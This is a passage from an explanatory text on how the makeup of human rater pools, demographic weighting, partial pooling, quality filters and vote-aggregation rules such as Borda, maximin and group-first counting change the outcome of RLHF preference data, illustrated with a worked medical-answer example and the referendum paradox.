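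So the composition of the rater pool can change the trained model. The paper describes the higher emotional awareness and lower toxicity as improvements, but it measures both by GPT-4o-mini's standard. Black and conservative raters were more willing to call a response emotionally aware, so a model trained on their ratings could suit them well but score lower with a stricter judge. Two human experts checked the judge on 50 responses and agreed with it 85% of the time. A consistent lean towards one group's standard would still affect the results over many responses, whereas random errors would largely cancel out.

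The number of raters behind each model was also small. The study had 138 Black raters, who judged five responses each and so gave at most 690 ratings per scale. The effects held across the seven base models, so they don't depend on one model, but all seven were trained on ratings from the same people. Another sample of Black and White raters might not produce the same gap.

### Majority voting compared with keeping every rating

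In another experiment, Ali and colleagues ignored the groups and tried five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. The table gives the change in toxicity score compared with the same models before this training.

| Training labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

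The paper's claim that preserving disagreement works 53% better than majority voting is based on toxicity scores from GPT-4o-mini, which fell by 0.242 when disagreement was preserved and by 0.158 under majority voting. These scores do not measure how well either model reflects the raters' views.

The training sets also differed in size. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 labels, while majority voting gave at most one for each of the 1,761 responses. Requiring unanimity left far fewer, since raters gave different ratings in 85% of cases, counting even "agree" and "strongly agree" as different. But size cannot be the main reason majority voting did worse, because averaging also left one label per response and did almost as well as keeping every rating.

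A more likely reason is how the majority vote worked. It took the most frequent of five possible ratings and broke ties at random. Each response had only 3.1 raters on average. Two raters tie whenever they disagree, and three tie when they all choose different ratings. In those cases the "majority" label is one rater's answer picked at random, which would explain why this method barely beat using a single rater. An average keeps some information from every rater. The experiment is good evidence against majority labels from about three raters on a five-point scale. It is much weaker evidence about a vote between two responses, where an odd number of raters can't tie unless they can abstain.

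### Age, ethnicity and politics in rankings of chat models

For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 chat models in a setting closer to everyday use. In this project, called HUMAINE, each participant chose a topic and wrote at least three messages, which went to two anonymous models at once. Participants then picked the better model, or declared a tie, on four specific qualities and overall. They came from 22 strata defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and one person could belong to several.

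Their statistical model extends Bradley–Terry in two ways, by allowing ties and by adjusting each chat model's score to the rater. When a rater compares models $i$ and $j$, the advantage of $i$ is

$$\eta=(\theta_i-\theta_j)+\frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(u_i-u_j)$$

where $\theta$ is a model's general score and $u$ adds up its adjustments for the rater's age, ethnic and political groups. Model $i$ wins with probability $e^{\eta}/(e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu)$, and a larger $\nu$ makes ties more common. With $\nu=0.22$, two equal models tie 10% of the time and each wins 45%. An advantage of 0.1 is enough to change that to 50% against 41%. The final ranking also weights the groups by their share of the population in census data.

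Preferences differed most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and did better with older participants. The models date from 2025, so the ranking is out of date, but the differences between age groups may well persist.

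Two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by 9.3 places on average, so even the age groups agree about most of the order. Some of the movement is probably noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a tiny change in score can move them several places. But noise would affect all three kinds of group, and the shift for age is about twice as large as the other two.

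Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which sells access to raters and so has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of raters matters. They have published the data, so others can check the analysis. The assumption that the adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics simply add together is worth checking, because it leaves the formula with no term for a preference that exists only among, say, young conservatives.

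Age had little effect on the ratings that Ali and colleagues collected, where it mattered only for helpfulness. This is compatible with the HUMAINE result, because Ali and colleagues asked about hostile or stereotyped answers to questions about gender, while HUMAINE asked about whole conversations on topics participants chose. HUMAINE is a poor source on safety. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked for the overall winner, probably because most of their conversations contained nothing to judge safety by.

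### Variation within countries

Raters can be grouped by country, but their preferences vary widely within each one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. The team hand-picked three of these responses to represent two opposite values and a balance between them. The fourth was a language model's default answer.

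The analysis used two value dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" (economic and physical security) to self-expression. Choices at one end of a dimension count as 0, choices at the other end as 1, and the balanced response as 0.5. A person's score is the average over their choices. In all five countries, scores centred near the middle, and a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values.

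Part of that spread must be noise. About 70% of the prompts concerned these two dimensions, so a person's score on each one is based on roughly seven choices. Someone who picked among the three prepared responses at random would typically score about 0.15 away from the centre. Even so, the survey gives little support to treating a country as a group with one preference.

The study also found that raters can only disagree about the options they see. Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers nearly always expressed secular and self-expressive values. These answers matched only 41% of people's scores, even when counting everyone who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each dimension. When a model produced four responses to a prompt, in 60–80% of cases none of the four expressed traditional values, or none expressed survival values.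 A rater who wanted such a response would have to choose a different one, and the data would not record that preference.

This limits even datasets with very diverse raters. PRISM, a 2024 dataset, covered 1,500 participants from 75 countries, but its responses were too similar for standard training methods to learn preferences along these two dimensions. Asking one model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" worked better. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten raters judged each of more than 2,500 of its prompts, which allows a much better estimate of how opinion divides than three raters would.

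### What a group label explains

Many researchers doubt that demographic labels are useful here, because they reveal little about individual raters. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained a limited part of the variation between raters. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), raters judged whether tweets were sexist. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, and demographics and unexplained variation together accounted for the other 8%.

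*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, reports that group traits influence judgments mainly on socially charged tasks and have no consistent effect on tasks such as rating how similar two words are. It cites evidence that moral values affect judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. The survey warns against the ecological fallacy of assuming that an individual rater thinks as their group does on average.

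Some of the evidence in favour of demographic labels is also ambiguous. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out that work such as jury learning found that models made better predictions when given raters' demographics, but did not compare them with models given only an ID for each rater. In a small pool, a combination of age, gender, race and education can nearly identify a person. The improvement may therefore come from recognising individuals rather than from what their groups have in common.

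These are good reasons not to predict a rater's vote from a label. They do not show that groups would choose the same behaviour, as the medical example makes clear. A gets 60% against B in Group 1 (five raters), 40% in Group 2 (ten raters) and 46.7% overall. The share of the variation in votes that lies between the groups is

$$\frac{\tfrac{5}{15}(0.60-0.467)^2+\tfrac{10}{15}(0.40-0.467)^2}{0.467\times0.533}\approx 0.036$$

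A rater's group explains less than 4% of the variation, yet the two groups have opposite majorities. This can happen because a difference between groups that is too small to predict individual ratings can still reverse a close vote. In the study of sexist tweets, demographics similarly explained at most 8% of the variance, but the odds that raters from Africa would call a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those of the comparison group.

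By the same arithmetic, groups can appear to differ when they don't. Five of the fifteen raters chosen at random would favour A over B 43% of the time, even though the pool favours B. A study needs nearly a hundred raters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true split of 60% against 40%. Few items in the studies above had close to that many raters, so the studies' conclusions about groups come from pooling many items. Pooling can establish a general tendency, such as women giving higher toxicity ratings, but not which of two particular responses a group prefers.

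### AI judges as stand-ins for groups

Developers who lack raters from a particular group can ask a language model to answer as a member of that group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 openly available models and 43,402 human ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. They compared whole distributions of ratings because averages can hide disagreement. For example, four men rated one comment in the data 2, 2, 3 and 3 on a five-point scale, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups have the same average, but the women disagree far more.

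Their measure of similarity depends on how far ratings would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of ratings at or below point $k$ in the two distributions,

$$s=1-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}|P_k-Q_k|$$

A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that all the ratings lie at opposite ends. The men and women in the example score 0.75.

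When no group was mentioned, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Among models trained to follow instructions, the average gap in match between White and Black raters was 0.047, while the gap between men and women was less than 0.01. The earlier *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023) found that most models were closer to women's ratings of politeness than to men's, so which group the models match best can vary with the models and the data. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' judgments of what counts as reasonable in law with people's, and found the models slightly but consistently closer to some demographic groups.

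Ali and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score the models they trained on separate groups' ratings. GPT-4o-mini was not among the 23 models, but Occhipinti and colleagues cite a study that found two proprietary models furthest from Black raters. If GPT-4o-mini has a similar lean, it may account for some of the 4.7-point gap between the models trained on White and Black raters' feedback.

Naming a group in the prompt often made models' ratings less similar to that group's. When instruction-trained models were told to judge offensiveness as a Black rater would, their similarity to actual Black raters fell by 0.074. It fell by 0.035 for both Asian raters and women, and by 0.087 for Black women. The prompts exaggerated real differences and introduced false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the texts 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but the prompt raised the models'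 ratings by 0.080. Women differed from the average by only 0.003, but the prompt raised the ratings by 0.039. Asian raters rated emails as slightly less polite than the average rater did, while models told to answer as Asian raters rated them as more polite.

Across the three tasks in that comparison, no racial or gender group of human raters had an average more than 0.052 from the overall average, about a fifth of one step on the five-point scale. A model that relies heavily on race or gender labels will therefore overestimate how far most people's ratings are from the average.

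Models that had not yet had instruction training matched every group more closely when the prompt named it, which suggests that later training introduces the problem. Larger models matched human raters better overall but were no better at using a group label. Occhipinti and colleagues advise against using such prompts instead of recruiting raters from the groups concerned.

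## Choosing whom the raters stand for and weighting them

In the medical example, the answer with a warning (B) beats the plain answer (A) 8–7 partly because ten of the fifteen raters come from Group 2. If those proportions are an accident of recruitment, the result is accidental too. To judge whether the proportions are right, the developer needs a target population, the people whose preferences the raters should represent.

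### Users, citizens, people affected and experts

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a claim to reflect people's preferences means little unless it specifies which people. A model can match a survey's national average without matching the average for one age group, or the reverse.

An assistant's users are the obvious group for the raters to represent. They read the answers and are affected by them, and the developer usually has some record of who they are. But current users are people who liked the product enough to stay, so following their votes does little for anyone it has put off. The developer must also decide whether to count people or conversations. If it counts conversations, someone who has fifty a day will have fifty times the influence of someone who has one.

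The case for citizens is that a widely used assistant affects what a whole society believes about health or politics, so everyone should have a say in how it behaves. Citizens are also the easiest population to describe, because a census gives their numbers by age, sex and ethnicity. The drawback is that a healthy person who will never ask the medical question gets the same vote as a patient who has just received a diagnosis.

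A developer could give the decision to the people the behaviour affects, here patients and perhaps their relatives. This fits the common view that those who bear the consequences of a rule should help make it, and it can include people who never use the assistant. But the people affected change from question to question, some have far more at stake than others, and there is rarely a list to recruit them from.

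There is a strong case for using experts as raters where some answers are factually wrong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, point out that ordinary raters may not know enough about nuclear reactors or software exploits to judge how dangerous a text about them is, and suggest checking such ratings against expert review. In the medical example, doctors can tell whether the warning in B is accurate, but they have no special authority over how bluntly a patient should want to hear the facts. It therefore makes sense to ask doctors whether the three answers are accurate and patients which one they prefer.

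### Post-stratification step by step

Suppose the developer chooses people with the medical condition as the target, and Group 1 makes up 60% of them but only a third of the pool. Post-stratification corrects the mismatch by giving every rater in a group the same weight:

$$v_g=\frac{\text{group's share of the target}}{\text{group's share of the pool}}$$

Each Group 1 rater gets 0.60 ÷ 0.333 = 1.8 votes, and each Group 2 rater gets 0.40 ÷ 0.667 = 0.6. The total is still fifteen votes. A now beats B, with 3 × 1.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 7.8 votes to B's 2 × 1.8 + 6 × 0.6 = 7.2. A also beats the referral to a doctor (C) by 9.6 to 5.4. A therefore replaces B as the Condorcet winner, although no rater has changed their ranking.

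Weighting changes the majority winner from B to A and the Borda winner from A to B. B beats C by 10.8–4.2 in the weighted count, which raises B's Borda score to +6.0, against +4.8 for A. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the weighted votes would therefore rank B first.

Weighting has a cost in precision, because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. A standard formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives the number of equally weighted raters who would carry about the same information:

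$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}=\frac{15^2}{5\times1.8^2+10\times0.6^2}\approx 11.4$$

A's weighted share of 52% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the fifteen raters' votes provide almost no evidence about which answer the target population prefers. Recruiting nine raters from Group 1 and six from Group 2 would have avoided the loss of precision from weighting, and the standard error would have been nearer 13 points.

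The method also assumes that the raters in each group resemble the rest of that group. A 70-year-old who does paid surveys online may not share the views of most 70-year-olds, and a larger weight only increases that rater's influence. Weighting also can't represent a group that has no raters in the pool. Finer groups may resemble the target better, but Wu and Bodhwani warn that an estimate for a narrow group, such as one combination of age, gender and religion, may rest on very few people. They add that the shares can depend on the question. Users who ask about medicine may be older than those who ask about code, so one set of weights for all prompts could be wrong for both.

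The census does not cover some traits that predict raters' judgments. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 raters each score the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Experience of online abuse and frequent use of social media were the strongest predictors of high scores, while race, income and religion did not predict scores on their own. All the personal traits together explained only about 2% of the variation. Still, a pool could match the census on age and ethnicity but contain too many frequent social media users, and the usual weights would not correct this.

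Correct population weights can make an overall estimate worse if the estimates for the largest groups are inaccurate. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, used language models to simulate the opinions of demographic groups and then combined them. Equal weights gave better overall estimates than population weights because the larger groups tended to have larger errors. This may not hold for human raters, because estimates based on their answers usually become more accurate as the group gets larger.

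### Partial pooling

With only five raters, Group 1's 60% for A could easily be chance. Partial pooling reduces such errors by drawing each group's estimate towards the average, and it draws small groups furthest. The statistical model that does this is hierarchical, meaning that it estimates the groups and the spread between them together. For a simple vote, the estimate for group $g$ is

$$\hat p_g=\lambda_g\,p_g+(1-\lambda_g)\,\bar p,\qquad \lambda_g=\frac{n_g}{n_g+\sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

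where $p_g$ is the share of the group's $n_g$ raters who chose A, $\bar p$ is the average, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of single votes within a group, and $\tau$ is how far groups typically lie from the average.

Suppose $\tau$ is ten percentage points. The variance of a single vote is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in both groups, so $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is 24. Group 1's own votes then count for 5/29 of its estimate, or 17%, and Group 2's for 10/34, or 29%. If the rest of each estimate comes from the pool's average of 46.7%, A's estimated support falls from 60% to 49.0% in Group 1 and rises from 40% to 44.7% in Group 2. Weighting these estimates to a target that is 60% Group 1 gives A 47.3%, and B wins again. With a hundred times as many raters and the same percentages, the groups' own votes would count for nearly all of each estimate, and A would win with 51.7%.

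Petrova and colleagues combine both techniques in their ranking of chat models. Their statistical model estimates $\tau$ from the votes, separately for age, ethnicity and politics, with a prior that favors small group differences. Because the model adds together its adjustments for the three traits, the census weighting needs only the population share of each group, not of every combination of groups.

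Partial pooling makes a small group's estimate more stable, but it can hide a real difference between that group and the others. Suppose 60% of the people Group 1 stands for prefer A. Five raters drawn at random from them will show a majority for A 68% of the time. After partial pooling with the figures above, the estimate exceeds 50% only if at least four of the five choose A, which happens 34% of the time. The typical error in the group's percentage falls from 22 points to 12, so the pooled estimate is closer to the truth on average, but it gets the group's majority preference wrong twice as often. A developer who wants to know whether a small group disagrees with the others should recruit more of its members.

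### The winner at every possible share

Since the right share of Group 1 depends on a contestable choice of target, it helps to work out the winner for all of them. Let $w$ be Group 1's share. Within Group 1, the margins are 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for A over C, and 1 for B over C, as shares of the group. Within Group 2, they are −0.2, 0.4 and −0.4. Averaging them with weights $w$ and $1-w$ gives

$$m(A,B)=0.4w-0.2,\quad m(A,C)=0.4-0.2w,\quad m(B,C)=1.4w-0.4$$

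A always beats C. A beats B when $w$ is above 0.50, and B beats C when $w$ is above 2/7, or about 0.286. When $w$ is below 2/7, the majorities form a cycle in which B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B.

| Group 1's share | Condorcet winner | Maximin | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | None | A | A |
| 0.20 to 0.286 | None | B | A |
| 0.286 to 0.50 | B | B | A |
| Above 0.50 | A | A | B |

Group 1 makes up 33.3% of the pool, and at that share B is the Condorcet winner. Under maximin, A wins at both ends of the range. Raising Group 1's share from 15% to 30% changes the choice from A to B, even though Group 1 prefers A to B. At 15%, B's loss to C kept it from winning. The extra raters all prefer B to C, so at 30% B no longer loses to C.

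The same unanimous preference explains the Borda column. A's Borda score is $0.2+0.2w$ and B's is $w-0.2$, so B's score rises five times as fast as A's as Group 1 grows. The rules therefore disagree at every share above 0.20 except one half, where A and B tie on Borda score.

Suppose Group 1 makes up 15% of citizens, 30% of users and 60% of people with the condition. Maximin chooses A for citizens, B for users and A for people with the condition, while Borda chooses A for citizens and users and B for people with the condition. More data could not settle this disagreement, because each choice can be right for its own target population.

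The developer may know the target share only roughly. If it lies between 25% and 45%, B wins under maximin throughout, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. The developer can also test the result by checking how far the target share is from the nearest value at which the winner changes.

### Quality filters change the composition too

A common way to spot careless raters is to check how often they agree with the majority. Suppose the developer in the medical example keeps only raters who agree with at least two of the three majority results (B over A, B over C and A over C). The filter removes the four who ranked A-C-B and the three who ranked C-B-A, all from Group 2, even though their rankings were sincere. Group 1 grows from a third of the pool to five-eighths. B's win, which had been close, becomes comfortable. Among the eight remaining raters, B beats A 5–3 and C 8–0, and Borda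 now chooses B instead of A.

Research on real filters supports the concern. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested two established statistical tools and a measure of agreement between raters as ways of finding spammers on tasks that partly depend on opinion. Careless raters' answers were often less random than those of sincere raters, since some careless raters gave the same answer every time. Methods that look for unusual answers could therefore remove people with minority opinions and leave spammers in. *NUTMEG* (2025) found in simulations that standard models of rater skill can treat a group's systematic disagreement as poor work. Its own model recovered the answers of both the majority and a minority with a quarter as much data, but it too worked less well when an item had very few minority raters.

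Another kind of filter selects raters by how consistent their own scores are. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on the PluriHarms ratings. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme compared with random sets of the same rater's scores. They split the raters at the median of this inconsistency measure. Then, for all raters and for each half separately, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with a cut-off of 50 out of 100.

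Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix gives 17 flips when only the consistent half of raters votes, which would be 11.3% of the dataset's 150 prompts, and another 11 when only the inconsistent half votes. Together these make 18.7%, so the 18.6% may include flips from both comparisons. The paper also describes the result as the effect of removing only the most inconsistent raters, but a split at the median removes half of all raters.

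Even 11% is a substantial change. The filter also makes the pool stricter, because the consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm on average. Weighting by demographic group would not undo this, because age, politics, education and the other recorded traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

The stricter pool may not be better, because the measure compares a rater's scores across different prompts on the same subject rather than testing whether the rater repeats an answer. Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater might score a mild question about self-harm at 10 and a dangerous one at 90. That rater would look less consistent than someone who scored everything on the subject at 80. The filter could therefore remove people for making distinctions a safety team would want.

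The evidence from repeated or reworded questions is stronger. In the PRISM dataset, one rater scored the same assistant greeting 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions, which can hardly reflect three considered views. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 identical exchanges that drew scores at least 15 points apart, and attributed 25 to raters having no real opinion and 14 to raters forming one on the spot. PluriHarms had only three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, but 17% of the ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points.

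These classifications depend on the researchers' judgment, and they accept that some unstable answers could express real but unsettled preferences. One rater gave a score of 87, and later 54, to a neutral reply about whether a celebrity was a good role model. The reply could reasonably seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another. A person who sees merit in both readings has a view about the question, even if they cannot express it in a single score. Dropping such raters leaves the decision to people who are more certain, and the study did not test whether the resulting reward models are any better.

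### Changes in a rater's judgment over time

The judgments of a fixed pool of raters can shift as the raters become tired or distressed, particularly after hours of disturbing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fraction $f$ of the votes come from raters in that state, and the state raises their chance of choosing a given response by $\delta$, that response's expected share of the vote rises by $f\delta$. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of the votes are affected and the chance changes by 15 percentage points, so the total moves by 3 points. In the medical example, a shift of 3.3 points towards A would bring it level with B.

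Collecting more votes under the same conditions would not remove this shift. It might also add less precision than the developer expects, because people who work for the same company on the same material may change together. For equal clusters of $n$ raters whose answers have correlation $\rho$ within each cluster, the effective sample size is the number of raters divided by $1+(n-1)\rho$. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters give about as much precision as 48 independent raters.

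All these figures are hypothetical. The evidence that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite for strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters. But a developer who records when each rater voted and on what could check whether preferences drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. Existing research on demographic groups would not detect this effect because it treats a rater's traits as fixed.

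### Estimating opinion from a few raters

All the corrections described so far work better with more raters, yet many datasets have only three to five per item. If a population prefers B to A by the pool's 53% to 47%, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will favour B only 56% of the time. If the population divides 80% to 20%, a majority of the five will match the population's majority 94% of the time. A small panel is therefore good enough for questions on which most people agree, but little better than chance on closely divided ones, where the choice of raters matters most.

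Small panels also often leave out small groups. If a group makes up a tenth of the pool, five raters drawn at random will include none of its members 59% of the time, and no weighting can then recover the group's opinion on that item.

A developer with money for 10,000 ratings could have five people judge each of 2,000 items or a hundred people judge each of 100 items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) studied this choice for comparisons of two AI models, using simulations based on seven datasets. With a fixed budget, rating fewer items but collecting as many as 100 ratings on each could make the comparison more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also found that collecting more ratings per item was an efficient way to reach a significant result, and that accounting for differences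 between raters requires a larger budget overall. Training a reward model is different because the model must also learn about a wide range of prompts. For a single policy decision such as the medical one, the relevant figure is the number of raters on that item.

Better statistical methods can reduce the number of raters needed, but how much they help depends on the kind of answer raters give. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, each answered on an 11-point scale. They used the answers of up to 20 crowdworkers to predict how the other 19 had answered. Their simple method shifted the distribution of the sampled answers towards a prior guess. The alternative was a model trained to predict the other group's distribution from the individual sampled answers.

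On the 11-point scale, the trained model needed about 54% fewer raters to match the simple method, and on a five-point version about 44% fewer. The advantage almost disappeared when the researchers reduced the answers to two options. To estimate how many people fall below a given point on the scale, the simple method uses only which side of that point each rater is on. This discards information that longer scales contain and two-option answers don't, such as how far each answer is from that point.

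The test covered one small panel answering survey questions, and the 19 people held back only roughly represent a population. The reason for the result should still apply to AI feedback. A developer who has raters score A, B and C on a scale could learn more from each person than one who only asks which is better. For a plain vote between A and B, the main remedy is to recruit more people. About 860 would be needed for a lead in the ratio 8 to 7 to fall outside the usual 95% margin of error around an even split.

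## Dividing raters into groups before counting

Even with enough raters and suitable weights, a developer must decide whether to count all the votes together or to find each group's choice first and then combine those choices. Counting by group first can make sense if a company wants each country it serves to have one vote, so that the largest country can't decide everything, or if it receives only one verdict from each firm that recruits its raters. But the two methods can give different results. A response that most raters reject can win most of the groups, and with three or more responses, one that every group chooses can lose when all the votes are counted together.

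### How a minority can win most of the groups

Suppose nine raters compare responses X and Y. Four choose X and five choose Y, so Y wins the pooled count. The developer then sorts the raters into three groups of three and gives each group one vote.

| Votes in the three groups | Groups for X | Groups for Y | Group-first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| XXY, XXY, YYY | 2 | 1 | X |
| XXX, XYY, YYY | 1 | 2 | Y |

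The nine votes are the same in both rows. X wins when its four supporters form narrow majorities in two groups and the third group contains only Y supporters. X loses when three of its supporters share a group. In elections, drawing district boundaries to get such a result is called gerrymandering. It can also happen by accident, since X wins in 60 of the 280 ways to sort nine people into three groups of three, or 21%.

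The same reasoning gives the smallest share of votes that can win. Let there be $g$ groups of $s$ raters each, with both numbers odd. A response needs $(g+1)/2$ groups, and $(s+1)/2$ votes in each of them, and it can do without any votes elsewhere. As a share of all $gs$ raters, that is

$$\frac{(g+1)(s+1)}{4gs}$$

With three groups of three raters, the smallest share of votes that can win is 4/9. With eleven groups of eleven it is 36/121, or about 30%, and with 101 groups of 101 it is 25.5%. The share falls towards one quarter as the number and size of the groups grow, because the winner needs just over half the votes in just over half the groups. With many large groups, a response can therefore win even if nearly three quarters of the raters reject it.

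Unequal groups make this worse. If the developer splits fifteen raters into groups of one, one and thirteen and gives each group one vote, two raters can outvote the other thirteen. Weighting each group's vote by its size solves that problem, but a response can still win with little more than a quarter of the raters. If there are only two unequal groups, size weights also let the larger one decide every question alone, as Group 2 would in the medical example, where it has ten of the fifteen raters.

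In the medical example, the answer with a warning (B) beats the plain answer (A) 8–7 in the pooled count, but dividing the raters into groups can reverse that result. If the developer sorts the fifteen raters at random into three groups of five, A wins at least two groups 28% of the time. With five groups of three, A wins 29% of the time. A developer who tried five random divisions into three groups would have an 81% chance of finding at least one that favours A. This can happen without dishonesty if a team looks at the results by age, then language, then region, and reports the division that seems most sensible. Choosing the division before anyone sees the votes avoids the problem.

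### How often the two counts disagree

Social choice researchers call this conflict the referendum paradox, because a parliament can reject a proposal that would have passed in a referendum. *Assessing the probability of the referendum paradox* (Lahrach and Merlin, 2010) repeats an example by the political scientist Hannu Nurmi. A country has 200 districts with 310,000 voters each. In 150 districts, 110,000 people vote yes and 200,000 vote no, and in the other 50 everyone votes yes. The proposal wins the popular vote by 32 million to 30 million, but it loses 150 to 50 in parliament if each representative votes with their district's majority.

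*The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election* (Feix, Lepelley and colleagues, 2002) estimates how often this would happen with two options and groups of equal size. It uses two models of a close vote. In the coin-flip model, every voter chooses at random, independently of the others. In the uniform model, X's share of the vote in each group is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so some groups strongly favour X and others strongly favour Y. The table gives the probability of a conflict when the groups are large.

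| Number of groups | Coin-flip model | Uniform model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 14.3% |
| Very many (an odd number) | about 20.5% | about 16.5% |

Small groups produce somewhat fewer conflicts. For three groups of three, the uniform model gives 9.4%, and the coin-flip model gives 10.5%.

Feix and colleagues estimated the figures in the last row by simulation. According to Lepelley, Merlin and Rouet (2011), in *Three ways to compute accurately the probability of the referendum paradox*, a 2007 paper questioned the limiting probability in a later version of the work. They explain the disagreement and offer further methods of calculation. A standard approximation also gives values close to the simulated ones. With many groups, the number of groups that X wins and X's total lead roughly follow a joint normal distribution with some correlation $\rho$. The chance that one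 favours X and the other favours Y is then

$$\frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average distance of a group's vote share from 50%, divided by the standard deviation of that share. In the coin-flip model, $\rho=\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which gives 20.6%. In the uniform model, $\rho=\sqrt{3}/2$, which gives exactly one sixth (16.7%).

Neither model gives X or Y any advantage, so these estimates apply only to near-ties. Feix and colleagues also modelled votes with a leader, spreading the groups' shares evenly over a limited range. With 51 groups, the counts conflict about 7% of the time if support for the leader ranges from 42% to 62%, and about 1.5% of the time if it ranges from 43% to 63%. With only three groups, their formula gives about 13% in both cases, because chance differences between so few groups often matter more than a lead of two or three points.

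In this model, the risk of a conflict depends on the ratio of the lead to the spread between groups. This should reassure developers somewhat, since demographic groups of raters mostly differ only modestly in their average judgments. If 51 groups lie within five points of the overall average, a conflict is very unlikely even with a two-point lead. But a developer with three or four groups and an 8–7 vote cannot rely on this result.

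The conflict also occurs in real elections. Lahrach and Merlin examined seven French local elections between 1985 and 2004 in 93 departments, each of which elects its council by district. In an average election, the side with more votes won fewer seats in 6.42 departments, or about 7%. This figure comes from the simplest of their four methods, which counts only votes for winning candidates, so it is a rough measure of what all the voters wanted. Feix and colleagues note that the conflict occurred in three of the ten closest US presidential elections between 1824 and 2000. One was the 2000 election, in which Al Gore won 48.4% of the vote to George W. Bush's 47.9%, but Bush won the presidency with 271 electoral votes.

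Groups of raters often differ greatly in size, as American states do. One compromise between equal votes and votes in proportion to size is to weight each group by the square root of its size. Lepelley, Merlin and colleagues studied this compromise for three groups under the coin-flip model in *Referendum paradox in a federal union with unequal populations*. They found that for some combinations of sizes, other weights make conflicts rarer than square-root weights do.

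### Rules that give the same result for every division

A developer could try to avoid the problem by choosing a rule that no division can affect. Chambers (2008), in *Consistent representative democracy*, calls this requirement representative consistency. To test a rule, the developer takes any set of raters, divides them into groups $K_1,\dots,K_m$, and applies the rule within each group. The developer then replaces every member's vote with the group's result and applies the same rule again. The final result must equal the result of the pooled count:

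$$f(\text{all votes})=f\big(f(K_1)^{K_1},\dots,f(K_m)^{K_m}\big)$$

The superscripts mean that each group's result counts once per member, so larger groups have more weight. Majority rule fails the test with the nine raters above. The two XXY groups become XXX and the YYY group stays the same, which turns a 5–4 win for Y into a 6–3 win for X.

Chambers considered votes in which each person names one option, and added two mild conditions. Unanimity requires that an option win if everyone names it, and anonymity requires that the result depend only on the votes, not on who cast them. The rules that meet all three conditions are what he calls partial priority rules, under which each voter can veto certain options.

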